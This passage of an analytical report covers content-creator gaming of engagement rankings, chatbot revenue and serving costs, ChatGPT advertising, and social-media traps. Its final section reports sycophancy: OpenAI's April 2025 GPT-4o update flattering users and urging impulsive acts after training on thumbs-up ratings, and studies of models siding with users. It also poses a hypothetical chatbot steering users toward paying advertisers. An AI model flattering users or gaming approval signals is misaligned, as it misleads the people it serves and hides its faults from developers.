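Here *t* is the user's tolerance for gaming, and *a* is the baseline benefit of a work that took no effort. The cost of gaming relative to quality is *c*, which is at least 0 and less than 1.

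Immorlica and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, where no creator could do better by changing strategy alone. Creators have to randomize in equilibrium, because if one always chose the same quality, a rival could win every time by going slightly higher. This randomness can be interpreted as the spread of quality among the works on a platform.

### Two creators and free gaming

Suppose there are two creators, gaming is free, and every user has a tolerance of 1 and a baseline benefit of 1. Users then accept any work whose gaming is no more than *Q* + 1, where *Q* is the work's quality. Because gaming is free and raises engagement, both creators game up to that limit. Engagement is then 2*Q* + 1, so the work of higher quality wins.

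The creators therefore compete on quality. Winning is worth 1 and a unit of quality costs 1, so neither creator chooses a quality above 1. In equilibrium, each picks a quality at random between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely. A work of quality 0.7 wins 70% of the time and costs 0.7, so it makes zero profit on average, as does every other level. The better of the two works has an average quality of 2/3, but the user's benefit is *Q* − (*Q* + 1) + 1, which is always 0.

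If the platform recommends a work at random, creators gain nothing from effort, so both make works with no quality and no gaming, and users get the baseline benefit of 1. Engagement ranking therefore gives users higher-quality works than random ranking does, but leaves them worse off.

Immorlica and colleagues prove that when all users are alike, they do worse under engagement ranking than under random ranking if works made without effort have positive value to them. If that value is zero or negative, users get nothing under either ranking. The advantage of random ranking is therefore limited to content that is worth something even when made without effort, which may be true of a friend's holiday photos but not of a guide to tax law. The model also fixes the number of creators. Random ranking gives each of them half the prize for no effort, and on an open platform that reward would attract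 anyone able to upload a file.

### Cheaper gaming means more quality and less benefit

In the game, works with more gaming also tend to be of higher quality. Users put up with gaming only if a work is good enough to make up for it, so a creator who adds quality can also add gaming. Immorlica and colleagues prove this for the case where all users are alike and gaming takes effort. If they are right, a misleading headline isn't a sign of a poor article, and quality and gaming aren't independent, contrary to the assumption in the earlier illustration of ranking.

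A more surprising theorem, which also assumes that users are all alike, is that the average quality people consume rises as gaming gets cheaper. Competition drives creators to spend as much as the prize is worth, so money they no longer spend on gaming goes into quality. Ranking directly by quality produces at least as much average quality, and ranking by engagement matches it only when gaming is free.

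Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms could therefore improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, since creators would spend less on working out how to game them. But higher quality doesn't always mean more benefit to users. In the two-creator case, raising the cost of gaming from zero to half the cost of quality cuts the average quality consumed from 0.67 to 0.14, yet it raises average benefit from 0 to 0.08. Users gain because some works then contain too little gaming to cancel out the baseline benefit. Besides writing articles, AI can write headlines and design thumbnails, so it probably makes gaming cheaper. In this example, cheaper gaming would raise the quality of what users consume but slightly reduce their benefit.

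### When AI makes quality cheaper

The model also extends to a case that Immorlica and colleagues don't consider, in which AI makes quality ten times cheaper. Everything else in the two-creator case stays the same, including free gaming. A unit of quality now costs 0.1, so creators choose a quality from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1.

| Ranking rule | Quality consumed, before AI | Quality consumed, with AI | User benefit, before AI | User benefit, with AI | Engagement, before AI | Engagement, with AI |
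|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement | 0.67 | 6.67 | 0 | 0 | 2.33 | 14.33 |
| By quality | 0.67 | 6.67 | 1.67 | 7.67 | 0.67 | 6.67 |
| At random | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Under engagement ranking, users consume work that is ten times better but gain nothing from it, because creators add a unit of gaming for every unit of quality. Under quality ranking, creators have no reason to game, and users receive the whole improvement. Under either rule, creators spend 0.5 each on average and make no profit, both before and after AI lowers their costs. In this model, the savings from AI therefore go to users if the platform ranks by quality, and to the platform, as extra engagement, if it ranks by engagement.

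This result depends on gaming having no upper limit, but a headline can mislead only so much. A limit of 3 makes no difference before AI, because creators never want more than 2. With AI, quality outgrows the gaming that creators can add, and average benefit under engagement ranking rises from 0 to about 4.7. AI's effect therefore depends heavily on whether it also gives creators new ways to game, such as headlines tailored to each reader.

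The tenfold rise in quality is also a high estimate, because it would require creators to spend as much as before and put the entire saving into better work. The illustrators in Chen and colleagues' experiment mostly used AI to finish sooner instead.

AI may also bring in more creators, which helps less here than in the model of draws. With ten creators instead of two, and quality costing as much to produce as before, each creator has a smaller chance of winning and so invests less. The average work's quality falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and the recommended work's quality falls from 0.67 to 0.53.

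### Audiences with different tolerances

Users differ in how much gaming they will accept. A creator can aim a sensational work at tolerant users or a more restrained one at fussier users. If the groups' tolerances differ enough, one work can't compete well for all of them. Each creator then competes for a smaller audience and invests less in quality.

Immorlica and colleagues construct audiences with *N* types of user in which the average quality consumed under engagement ranking is at most 1/*N*, even when creators can game the ranking at no cost. With ten types, the average is at most 0.1, compared with 2/3 under quality ranking. Engagement ranking always produces at least as much engagement as quality ranking when all users are alike, but it can produce less when there are enough types. A platform that earns money from engagement might therefore do better to rank by quality if its audience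 is varied enough, though quality is much harder to measure.

Engagement ranking can also do better when audiences are mixed. In a variant of the model with two types of user, it can beat random ranking when the types are fairly similar, though it can still do worse than random when they are very different. Work that is just good enough to keep fussy users gives tolerant users some benefit. The result that users get nothing therefore depends on audiences being uniform, or on feeds being personalized so well that creators can target each group exactly.

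### A test on Twitter

Immorlica and colleagues looked for the predicted link between quality and gaming in a survey of 1,730 Twitter users. Each person had answered questions about the top ten tweets in their personalized feed and in a chronological one. The researchers measured quality by the number of likes and gaming by how angry the author seemed, on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Correlation between likes and anger | All tweets | Political tweets | Other tweets |
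|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized feed | 0.131 | 0.092 | 0.048 |
| Chronological feed | 0.086 | 0.138 | 0.004 |

All the correlations are positive but weak, and the smallest is indistinguishable from zero. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that people may use the anger scale differently, which would hide a stronger link.

A more basic problem is that likes are a form of engagement. If anger attracts likes, the two will be correlated even when angry tweets are no better than calm ones. In the personalized feed, the correlation is also higher for all tweets together than for political or non-political tweets alone, so part of it probably reflects differences between the two groups. The data are consistent with the model but give it little support.

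### Whether users know when to leave

In the game, gaming is limited only because users turn down works that would leave them worse off. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, consider users who can't always stop consuming. They compare a feed to a bowl of crisps at a party. If a guest empties the bowl, the host can't tell from that alone whether the guest wants a refill or hopes the host will take the bowl away.

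Their model gives each user an impulsive side and a considered side. If an item in the feed appeals to impulse, the user goes on to the next one automatically. Otherwise the considered side decides whether to leave. The *moreishness* of the content, *p*, is the chance that an item sets off the impulse to continue. Suppose a user wants *n* items on average, each worth *v*, and that every item takes time worth 1. After the user has had enough, impulse adds an average of *p*/(1 − *p*) unwanted items. This gives

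benefit of a visit = *n*(*v* − 1) − *p*/(1 − *p*),

length of a visit = *n* + *p*/(1 − *p*).

For a user who wants two items worth 3 each, the results are:

| Moreishness, *p* | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items per visit | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Benefit of a visit | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

If a platform made its content steadily more moreish, visits would get three times as long before the user suddenly quit. Engagement is highest exactly where the user's benefit reaches zero. The creators' game has the same result, but here it requires neither competition between creators nor a greedy platform. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants to help its users and takes long visits as a sign that they are happy.

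Some moreishness can be good for users if the items that are harder to put down are also more enjoyable. High engagement can also be misleading when content takes longer than necessary to give people what they came for, as when a series of instructional videos covers what one short video could. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximizing engagement is nearly the best policy for users if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. Cheap production probably makes the second condition harder to meet, since it adds many weak works to a market that still has good ones.

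Users in this model still know the average benefit of a visit, and they stay away if it is below zero. If they overestimate it, they can keep visiting even when it is negative. In the two-creator game, suppose users overestimate the benefit of every work by 0.5. Creators can then add another 0.5 of gaming before anyone leaves, and users end up with a benefit of −0.5. The considered side's knowledge therefore matters more than its self-control. Users without self-control can lose everything they would have gained, but they end up worse off on average than if they had never visited only if they are also mistaken about the benefit.

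Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who gave up social media seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier. This is consistent with social media having an average benefit near zero and leaving some users worse off. The experiments don't establish whether the cause is impulse, misjudgement or something else.

Longer visits can mean that a platform's content is getting better or only that it is getting more moreish. Counting visitors as well helps the platform tell which, because longer visits by fewer people suggest the content has become more moreish.

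### Models of human and AI creators

Several models that do include AI give more optimistic predictions about quality, largely because they leave out gaming. They follow earlier work such as *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022), where the platform shows each user the work with the highest predicted value for that user. Creators can win users only by making better works or works that suit someone's taste more closely. When it is expensive to please everyone at once, creators specialize in different genres, which can let them earn a profit. This suggests that specialized creators might keep part of any saving from AI, whereas those in the two-creator game lose all of it to competition.

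*Generative AI, Information Supply and Quality Online* (Krasowski, 2026) models people who look things up either on websites or through a chatbot that combines information from those websites. AI makes websites cheaper to set up but also takes some of their visitors. If AI halves the set-up cost, the number of websites rises by a third when it takes a third of users, but falls by half when it takes three-quarters.

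While the chatbot is weak, AI lowers the average quality of what people consume, because cheaper entry brings in weaker websites and some people use the chatbot despite its poor answers. Once the chatbot is good enough, average quality rises above the level without AI. The initial fall is less worrying than it sounds because cheaper entry by itself only adds websites, as in the milder kind of quality dilution. The recovery is less certain because it depends on visitors preferring better websites, and a website that attracted visitors by gaming would weaken the link between quality and visits.

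*GenAI vs. Human Creators* (Ai, Simchi-Levi and Xu, 2025) presents a model in which AI can raise both revenue and welfare. A platform needs a fixed amount of content in each field. It buys some from human creators and uses AI to generate more from it. The AI's output counts towards the fixed amount, so the platform needs less human work. Revenue in this model rises when the platform pays creators less, and welfare rises when creators spend less on production. Because the amount of content that users need is fixed, the model assumes, rather than tests, that they are served equally well. The paper weights content by quality and gives click-through rate as one possible measure of it. Under that measure, a misleading headline that attracts more clicks would count as extra output.

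This is a cost-reducing innovation, like the bakery's new oven. Users can gain more directly when AI serves people nobody served before. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) includes a case where AI content sells only to such people, and human creators' prices and sales don't change.

*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) describes a 2025 model by Gao, Wang and Huang in which AI helps creators make better content and move more freely between topics. In that model, quality can rise while creativity and welfare fall.

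Other models focus on whether human creators survive. In *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition* by Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), creators share an audience in proportion to how much they produce, and the AI's output depends on how much human work it can learn from. When anyone can use AI for free, the least efficient creators switch to it, and more of them switch when more creators compete for the same audience. In simulations, better AI reduced total human output and earnings, although the average creator who kept working without AI did better. The model measures welfare by creators' earnings and combines the quality and quantity of their work in one number, so it can't show whether users benefit.

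Because AI learns from human work, the market may also never settle. In an example from Yao and colleagues, one of two creators switches to AI, and the other faces more competition and produces less. The AI then has less to learn from, so the first creator goes back to working without it. That gives the second a reason to try AI, and the cycle repeats. Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Content Creation with Spillovers*, find a similar problem when shared AI models let creators benefit from each other's efforts, which tempts them to rely on those efforts. There may be no stable outcome whether the platform gives all its attention to the best work or divides it in proportion to quality. So ranking by quality might not produce a steady supply of good work, even if the platform could measure quality perfectly.

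When chatbots answer questions directly, creators compete to be cited in the answer rather than for a place in a ranking. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) models publishers who rewrite their pages to be cited. If the chatbot cites only the page closest to its answer, publishers may go on rewriting forever. Some other citation rules guarantee that publishers eventually stop, but in simulations these rules sometimes produced much less welfare than rules without that guarantee. A chatbot's developer may therefore have to choose between keeping sources stable and serving people better.

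## How revenue and serving cost decide whether more use is wanted

Whether a platform wants its ranking to reward engagement depends partly on how much it profits from an extra hour of use. A video site gains from almost any extra hour, because showing an existing video to one more person costs very little. A chatbot has to compute a new answer each time, so its provider can lose money on a user who stays longer.

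### When another hour pays

Suppose a provider's monthly profit from one user is

*p* + (*a* − *c*)*h*,

where *p* is the subscription fee, *a* is advertising revenue per hour, and *h* is the number of hours the person uses the service. The *serving cost*, *c*, is what the provider pays in computing for each further hour. The formula leaves out fixed costs, such as training the model, because they don't change when one person chats for longer.

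An extra hour of use changes profit by *a* − *c*, the ad revenue from that hour minus the cost of serving it. A flat subscription fee stays the same however many hours are used, so without ads each extra hour costs the provider *c*. With ads, an extra hour becomes profitable once *c* falls below *a*.

The table shows how many cents a provider gains or loses from one more hour of use if advertising brings in 5 cents an hour. The last row is for a provider that shows no ads and charges by the hour at 25% above its serving cost.

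| Serving cost per hour | 20 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | −20 | −10 | −5 | −2 | −1 |
| Advertising | −15 | −5 | 0 | +3 | +4 |
| Pay-per-use | +5 | +2.5 | +1.25 | +0.5 | +0.25 |

A feature that ends every answer with a tempting follow-up question might keep each of a billion users chatting for an extra hour a month. If each extra hour brought in 5 cents from advertising and cost 20 cents to serve, the provider would lose $150 million a month. If the serving cost fell to 1 cent, the provider would make a profit of $40 million a month, even though the feature would be worth no more to users than before. A high serving cost therefore discourages the provider from increasing engagement, and cheaper computing removes that restraint.

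When *c* is above *a*, the provider has a reason to cap free use, but the cap also limits useful hours. It stops a student halfway through a maths problem as well as someone chatting out of habit. The provider may also save money by giving free users a smaller model, which usually lowers quality. As computing gets cheaper, the provider has less reason to do either.

Under a subscription, extra hours of use can still be profitable if they make people more likely to renew. Suppose a subscriber who stays is worth $100 in future profit, and one more hour of use raises the chance of renewal by a tenth of a percentage point. That hour is worth 10 cents to the provider, so it is profitable if it costs less than 10 cents to serve. Cheaper computing can therefore give a subscription provider a reason to seek more engagement too, but only for hours that affect renewal. If someone would be just as likely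 to renew after getting an answer in ten minutes as in an hour, the subscription provider prefers ten minutes, while a provider with profitable ads prefers the hour.

A subscription provider profits most from subscribers who pay every month and never log in, so it can gain from making it tedious to cancel.

Under pay-per-use, the provider wants more use at any serving cost, as long as it charges more than that cost. The price restrains use, since a user who has to pay 25 cents for another hour has a reason to ask whether the hour is worth it. That restraint weakens as computing gets cheaper, because when an hour costs 1 cent to serve, the user pays only 1.25 cents. Pay-per-use also gives the provider a reason to make each job take longer, as a taxi meter does for the driver. A provider that bills for every step its AI agent takes can earn more if the agent takes twenty steps where eight would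 do, and few customers could tell.

### What users gain under each model

In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, impulse keeps people consuming after they have had enough. The model can show how the source of revenue affects users. In the earlier example, a user wants two items worth 3 each, and every item takes time worth 1. Suppose each item costs the provider 0.5 to serve. The provider either earns 1 per item from advertising or charges a fee equal to what the visit is worth to the user.

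| Moreishness of the content | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items per visit | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Benefit before any fee | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Profit from advertising | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Profit from the fee | 3 | 1.5 | −3 |

The provider earns most from the content that benefits the user most when it charges the fee, but from the content that gives the user no benefit when it relies on advertising. If serving an item cost 1.5 instead of 0.5, an ad-funded provider would lose money on every item and have no reason to make users want more of its content.

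The fee in this example equals the user's entire benefit, so users gain only if competition or some other limit keeps the price down. The example also assumes that people know what a visit is worth to them. If they overestimate that value, a provider can charge for benefits they never receive, which may have happened to DoNotPay's customers.

Michael Spence and Bruce Owen studied the same choice for television in 1977. They argued that a broadcaster funded by advertising cares how many people watch a programme, not how much they would pay to see it, so it tends to neglect programmes that a small audience would value highly. They found a similar but weaker bias in pay television, which can charge that audience more.

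However, charging viewers isn't always better for society. Simon Anderson and Stephen Coate showed in 2005 that a market can produce too much or too little advertising, depending on how much the ads annoy viewers and benefit advertisers. They also showed that letting broadcasters charge for programmes can reduce total welfare. A price turns away some people who would have enjoyed the programme, even though serving them would have cost almost nothing. As *c* falls, this argument for free chatbots gets stronger, but so does the provider's incentive to prolong their use.

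### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced on 16 January 2026 that it would test advertising in ChatGPT. Under the plan in OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), logged-in adults in the United States would see ads if they used the free version or Go, an $8-a-month subscription. More expensive subscriptions would have no ads. OpenAI planned to put labelled ads below relevant answers and keep them away from sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics. A Go subscriber would bring in both a fee and advertising revenue, so paying for a chatbot doesn't necessarily remove the provider's incentive to encourage more use.

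The test began on 9 February at $60 per thousand views, or 6 cents a view, according to the trade site PPC Land. At that price, one ad an hour would have brought in more than the 5 cents assumed above. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August. By 21 October, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

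In early December, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put ChatGPT's annualized ad revenue at $3 billion, up from $2 billion before the holidays (EconoTimes, *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*, 2026). The higher figure extrapolates from a single day, Cyber Monday, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI шукає нові джерела прибутку на тлі уповільнення зростання доходів* (2026), so $2 billion is a safer guide. That is about 4% of OpenAI's total revenue, which was running at roughly $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026).

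ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, so $2 billion a year is about 14 cents a month per user. If the average user spent just under three hours a month on ChatGPT, *a* would be 5 cents. It would be higher for people who see ads, since the 1.2 billion include subscribers to ad-free plans.

The serving cost is harder to estimate. DeepLearning.AI's *ChatGPT Shows Ads* estimates that OpenAI's computing cost more than $9 billion in 2025. Spread over a billion users, that would be 75 cents a month each, about five times the advertising revenue. But much of the total was probably for training and business customers, which *c* for a free user doesn't include, so it is unclear whether *c* has fallen below *a* for the typical free user. It probably has for some uses, since a short text answer takes far less computing than an agent that works for an hour.

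OpenAI's paid plans also show how a high serving cost limits use. InternetUA reports that after releasing GPT-6.2 in November, OpenAI warned subscribers that they would use up their allowances 40% faster with one version of the model and 25% faster with another. Heavy users would have to buy extra capacity more often or move to a more expensive plan. The plans work like a flat subscription up to the allowance and like pay-per-use above it. OpenAI saves money when subscribers use less than their allowance, and it gains from further use once they pay for more.

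### Clicks instead of hours

The formula treats every hour as equally valuable to advertisers, but this is increasingly untrue of ChatGPT's ads. By August, advertisers in most campaigns paid for clicks or for outcomes such as purchases. EMARKETER's *OpenAI says ChatGPT ad revenues have grown 25% in weeks* cites OpenAI's figure that 20% of weekly users show "commercial intent". If all the advertising revenue came from those users, each would bring in about 70 cents a month and everyone else nothing. Someone who spends two minutes choosing a mattress and clicks on an ad would then bring in more than someone who talks about loneliness for two hours, since OpenAI's rules keep ads away from conversations about mental health.

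ChatGPT's ads therefore give OpenAI less reason to maximize time spent than ads give a video site, where more viewing directly means more ads. OpenAI still has indirect reasons to want long conversations. A person who chats every evening is more likely to open ChatGPT when they want to buy a mattress. According to OpenAI's August announcement, the ad system may also draw on a person's wider use of ChatGPT, depending on their country and settings. If so, an hour of conversation without ads could make later ads more valuable.

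Companies paid for clicks and purchases also have a reason to influence what people buy. Suppose two hotels would suit a traveller, but the better one pays the chatbot's company nothing and the other pays it $10 per booking. The company earns more if the chatbot recommends the worse hotel, even if the conversation gets shorter. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) argues that this kind of influence would be harder to notice in a conversation than on a page of search results. The essay cites a review of 121 randomized trials that found AI models as good as humans at changing people's attitudes and behaviour.

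Those trials show that AI can persuade people, but not that a company uses it to favour advertisers. The essay offers no evidence that payments have changed ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI's rules forbid this. But a traveller who enjoys the second hotel can't tell that the first was better, so customer satisfaction would be weak evidence that a company was following such a rule.

### What companies say about time spent

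In its January principles, OpenAI says "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" and promises to put users' trust and experience ahead of revenue. The August announcement says that the company's measures of trust, relevance and overall experience stayed strong as ads spread, but gives no figures.

A company could keep the promise about time and still optimize for other kinds of engagement, such as the number of days people return, the number of messages they send or how often they click on ads. Outsiders also can't easily check what measures a company uses to decide which version of a model to release.

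The commercial pressure on OpenAI seems to be growing. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that the company wants employees to focus on short-term revenue instead of expanding its user base. Longer conversations might raise revenue, but so would a better product for businesses. Either way, the pressure makes a promise to put trust ahead of revenue harder to keep.

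Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would keep its assistant, Claude, free of advertising. It argued that ads would give it a reason to maximize how long people use Claude and how often they come back, whereas the most useful conversation may be a short one. The decision costs Anthropic less than it would cost a company with a billion free users, because much of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses. Anthropic still earns more when developers use its models more, because it charges them for the amount of text the models process.

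*ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Google said in January it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app. That is a much weaker commitment than ruling them out, and Google already showed ads in AI Mode, the chatbot version of its search engine. Microsoft's Copilot and Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, also carried ads before ChatGPT did.

### Popular products that users would rather do without

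A company can keep earning money from a product that makes its users worse off, because users don't always leave. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, they may stay because they overestimate what they get. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, found evidence of another reason. When everyone else uses a product, people may be better off using it too, even though they would prefer that it didn't exist.

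They define two measures of what a product is worth to a user. Let *u*(1, *X*) be a person's benefit from using it when a share *X* of other people use it, and *u*(0, *X*) their benefit from not using it. For a free product,

individual surplus = *u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, *X*),

market surplus = *u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, 0).

Individual surplus compares using the product with not using it while others do, and market surplus compares using it with a world where nobody does. The two are equal if other people's use doesn't affect non-users. If being left out is unpleasant, *u*(0, *X*) is negative, and standard estimates of consumer surplus, which measure individual surplus, overstate what users gain from the product's existence.

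Bursztyn and colleagues estimated both measures in 2023 through experiments on TikTok and Instagram with more than 1,000 students at American colleges. They first asked students how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. Then they asked how much students would need if the researchers had also asked all other participating students at their university to deactivate in return for payment. Finally, they asked whether students would pay, or would need to be paid, to have every participant's account deactivated, including their own. They told students that this joint deactivation would happen if two-thirds of the students at their university signed up.

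The table gives averages for active users from the revised manuscript of November 2024.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to quit if others are asked to as well | $39 | $37 |
| Amount users would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

TikTok is worth $55 to the average user on the individual measure and −$24 on the market measure. The $79 difference is the implied cost of being the one person left out. When asked why they stayed on the platforms, users most often cited fear of missing out.

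Another possible explanation is that students dislike technology companies or seeing other people on their phones. To test this, Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with map apps, which do little harm to people who don't use them. Market surplus for the map apps was again lower than individual surplus, but clearly positive. So general dislike of technology may explain part of the result for TikTok and Instagram, but probably not all of it.

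The sample is a bigger limitation. Students may care more than other people about what their friends are doing, and only 57% of those who started the TikTok survey and 46% for Instagram agreed to take part in the deactivation study. The share of women was also higher in the sample than on the platforms. Participants thought there was only about a 45% chance that the researchers would carry out the mass deactivation of Instagram. Those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less, which suggests that doubts about the plan made the results look milder. The experiments are good evidence that such traps exist, but weak evidence of how much social media harms the whole population.

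A provider funded by advertising earns as much per hour from a student who opens TikTok because everyone else is on it as from one who is glad it exists. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that companies even have an incentive to make life worse for people who don't use their products. Their example is the green bubble that marks Android users' messages on an iPhone, which may embarrass those users into buying iPhones.

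### Acemoglu's estimate and its critics

If people pay for things that make them worse off, or advertisers pay on their behalf, GDP can rise while welfare falls. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) considers this possibility for the new tasks AI may create, such as designing algorithms for online manipulation. Acemoglu quantified these "bad tasks" in a May 2024 draft.

The calculation uses an earlier draft of the study by Bursztyn and colleagues. According to a summary of that draft by the Becker Friedman Institute, users would have to be paid $59 to quit TikTok and $47 to quit Instagram if they quit on their own, but would pay $28 and $10 for everyone to quit. The averages are $53 and $19, so every dollar of apparent value comes with a loss of about 36 cents. If harmful new tasks added 2% to GDP, they would lower welfare by 2% × 0.36, or 0.72%. (The May 2024 draft of the calculation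 misprints this as 0.072%.) With the figures from the later manuscript of the study, the averages are $51 and $15, and the welfare loss falls to about 0.59%.

For comparison, Acemoglu expects AI to raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by at most 0.66% over ten years. His estimate excludes the harm from bad tasks. If both figures were right, that harm could cancel most or all of the gain, though productivity and welfare aren't the same thing.

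The 0.72% is better read as an illustration than a forecast. It applies what students felt about two apps to a whole category of future AI products. It also treats the $53 as revenue, but TikTok and Instagram are free and probably earn much less from a typical user. If a platform earned $5 a month from each user and left them $19 worse off, the loss would be $3.80 per dollar of revenue, and revenue of 2% of GDP would correspond to a welfare loss of 7.6% of GDP. The method could therefore understate the harm as easily as overstate it.

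The economist Tyler Cowen raised a broader objection in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, a Marginal Revolution post about an earlier draft of the paper. He argued that much of AI's benefit will come from new goods that people could not buy before at any price, and that Acemoglu counts the bad ones without evidence that they outnumber the good ones. The therapy chatbot tested on people who would otherwise have been on a waiting list may be a good new task. If such services also added 2% to GDP, and people valued them at $1.36 for every dollar they cost, they would cancel the whole loss.

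Acemoglu gives three reasons for leaving out good new tasks: they are hard to measure, the industry is concentrating on automation and advertising instead, and they may require new institutions and policies. The difficulty of measuring them is a fair reason to omit them from a productivity forecast, but it doesn't justify quantifying only the harmful tasks, especially since their effects are just as hard to measure.

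Cowen also doubts that AI tools are traps in the way social media may be. People who wish image generators had never existed don't feel they have to use one because all their friends do. That seems right for most private uses of a chatbot, since nobody feels left out when a neighbour gets help with a tax form. For these uses, the map apps are probably a better comparison than TikTok. The argument is less convincing where AI helps people compete. On Freelancer.com, an applicant whose rivals all send polished, AI-written letters has a reason to send one too, even if applicants as a group would do better if nobody did.

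## Assistants trained on what users approve of and return to

A feed can only rank existing works, most of which have to appeal to many people at once. An assistant such as ChatGPT writes a new reply each time, and tailoring it to each person costs almost nothing extra. If two brothers argue over a loan and each asks the assistant who was right, it can tell each of them that he was.

In the creators' game, tolerant users were partly protected because they shared an audience with fussier ones. An assistant responds to each user separately, so its tolerant users lack this protection. If it learned how much flattery each person accepts, it could give each person that amount.

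### From ratings to a new assistant

Developers train a language model on a great deal of text, then on examples of good replies, and then by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this last stage. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover such questions as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. A signal based on users' approval typically works in four steps:

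1. Users give replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or choose the better of two.
2. The developer trains a reward model to predict these judgements.
3. Reinforcement learning changes the assistant so that its replies score higher with the reward model.
4. The developer releases the new assistant, and users' ratings of it can go into training the next one.

Reinforcement learning changes what the assistant writes, so a flaw in the reward model can affect every later conversation, whereas best-of-n selection only picks from replies the assistant would have written anyway.

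Even a slight preference among users can have a large effect. Reward models usually assume that the share of people who prefer reply A to reply B is

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))),

where *r* is a reply's score. Suppose 60% of users prefer a flattering reply to a candid one, which gives the flattering reply a score about 0.4 higher. Developers usually add a penalty, of strength β, for moving far from the way the assistant wrote before. With the standard penalty, full training multiplies the odds of the flattering reply by 1.5^(1/β), because 60 to 40 is odds of 1.5. An assistant that used to write each reply half the time would then write the flattering one 60% of the time if β is 1, 88% if β is 0.2, and 98% if β is 0.1. In the last case, four in ten users prefer candour and hardly any of them get it.

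How well users' approval tracks their benefit depends on what they know when they rate a reply. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula can try it before rating the reply, but a user who asks whether to leave a job knows only how the advice felt, and may not find out for a year whether it was good.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. By OpenAI's own account, the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began to restore the previous version the next day.

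The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes that are harmless individually can be harmful together. Suppose a candid reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering reply scores 5 and 9. If the thumbs signal has 35% of the weight, the candid reply scores higher overall, by 6.95 to 6.4. Raising that weight to 40% still leaves it ahead, by 6.8 to 6.6. But a second increase of the same size brings the weight to 45%, and the flattering reply wins by 6.8 to 6.65. Training then favors flattery, although neither change would have caused this alone.

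Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test, which compares two versions on different users, seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at this stage. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

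The A/B test was a poor safeguard because OpenAI judged it partly by thumbs ratings, the same measure that had caused the problem. A model that had learned to get thumbs-ups was likely to pass. The expert testers were the only check that didn't depend on users' approval or a fixed set of questions.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, attributes the problem to putting too much weight on short-term feedback. Neither account gives figures for how much each change contributed, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. The episode is good evidence that user approval can mislead a developer during both training and testing, but weaker evidence that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were the main cause.

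### Advice that people prefer

To find out whether users approve of replies that harm them, researchers need a measure of harm that doesn't depend on approval. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses people's willingness to make up after a quarrel as its measure.

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 AI models took the user's side. The models endorsed what users had done, or planned to do, 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had blamed the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

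Three experiments with 2,405 Americans followed. In two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply that either backed them or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight turns.

| | Imagined quarrels | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +43% to +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −21% to −28% | −10% |

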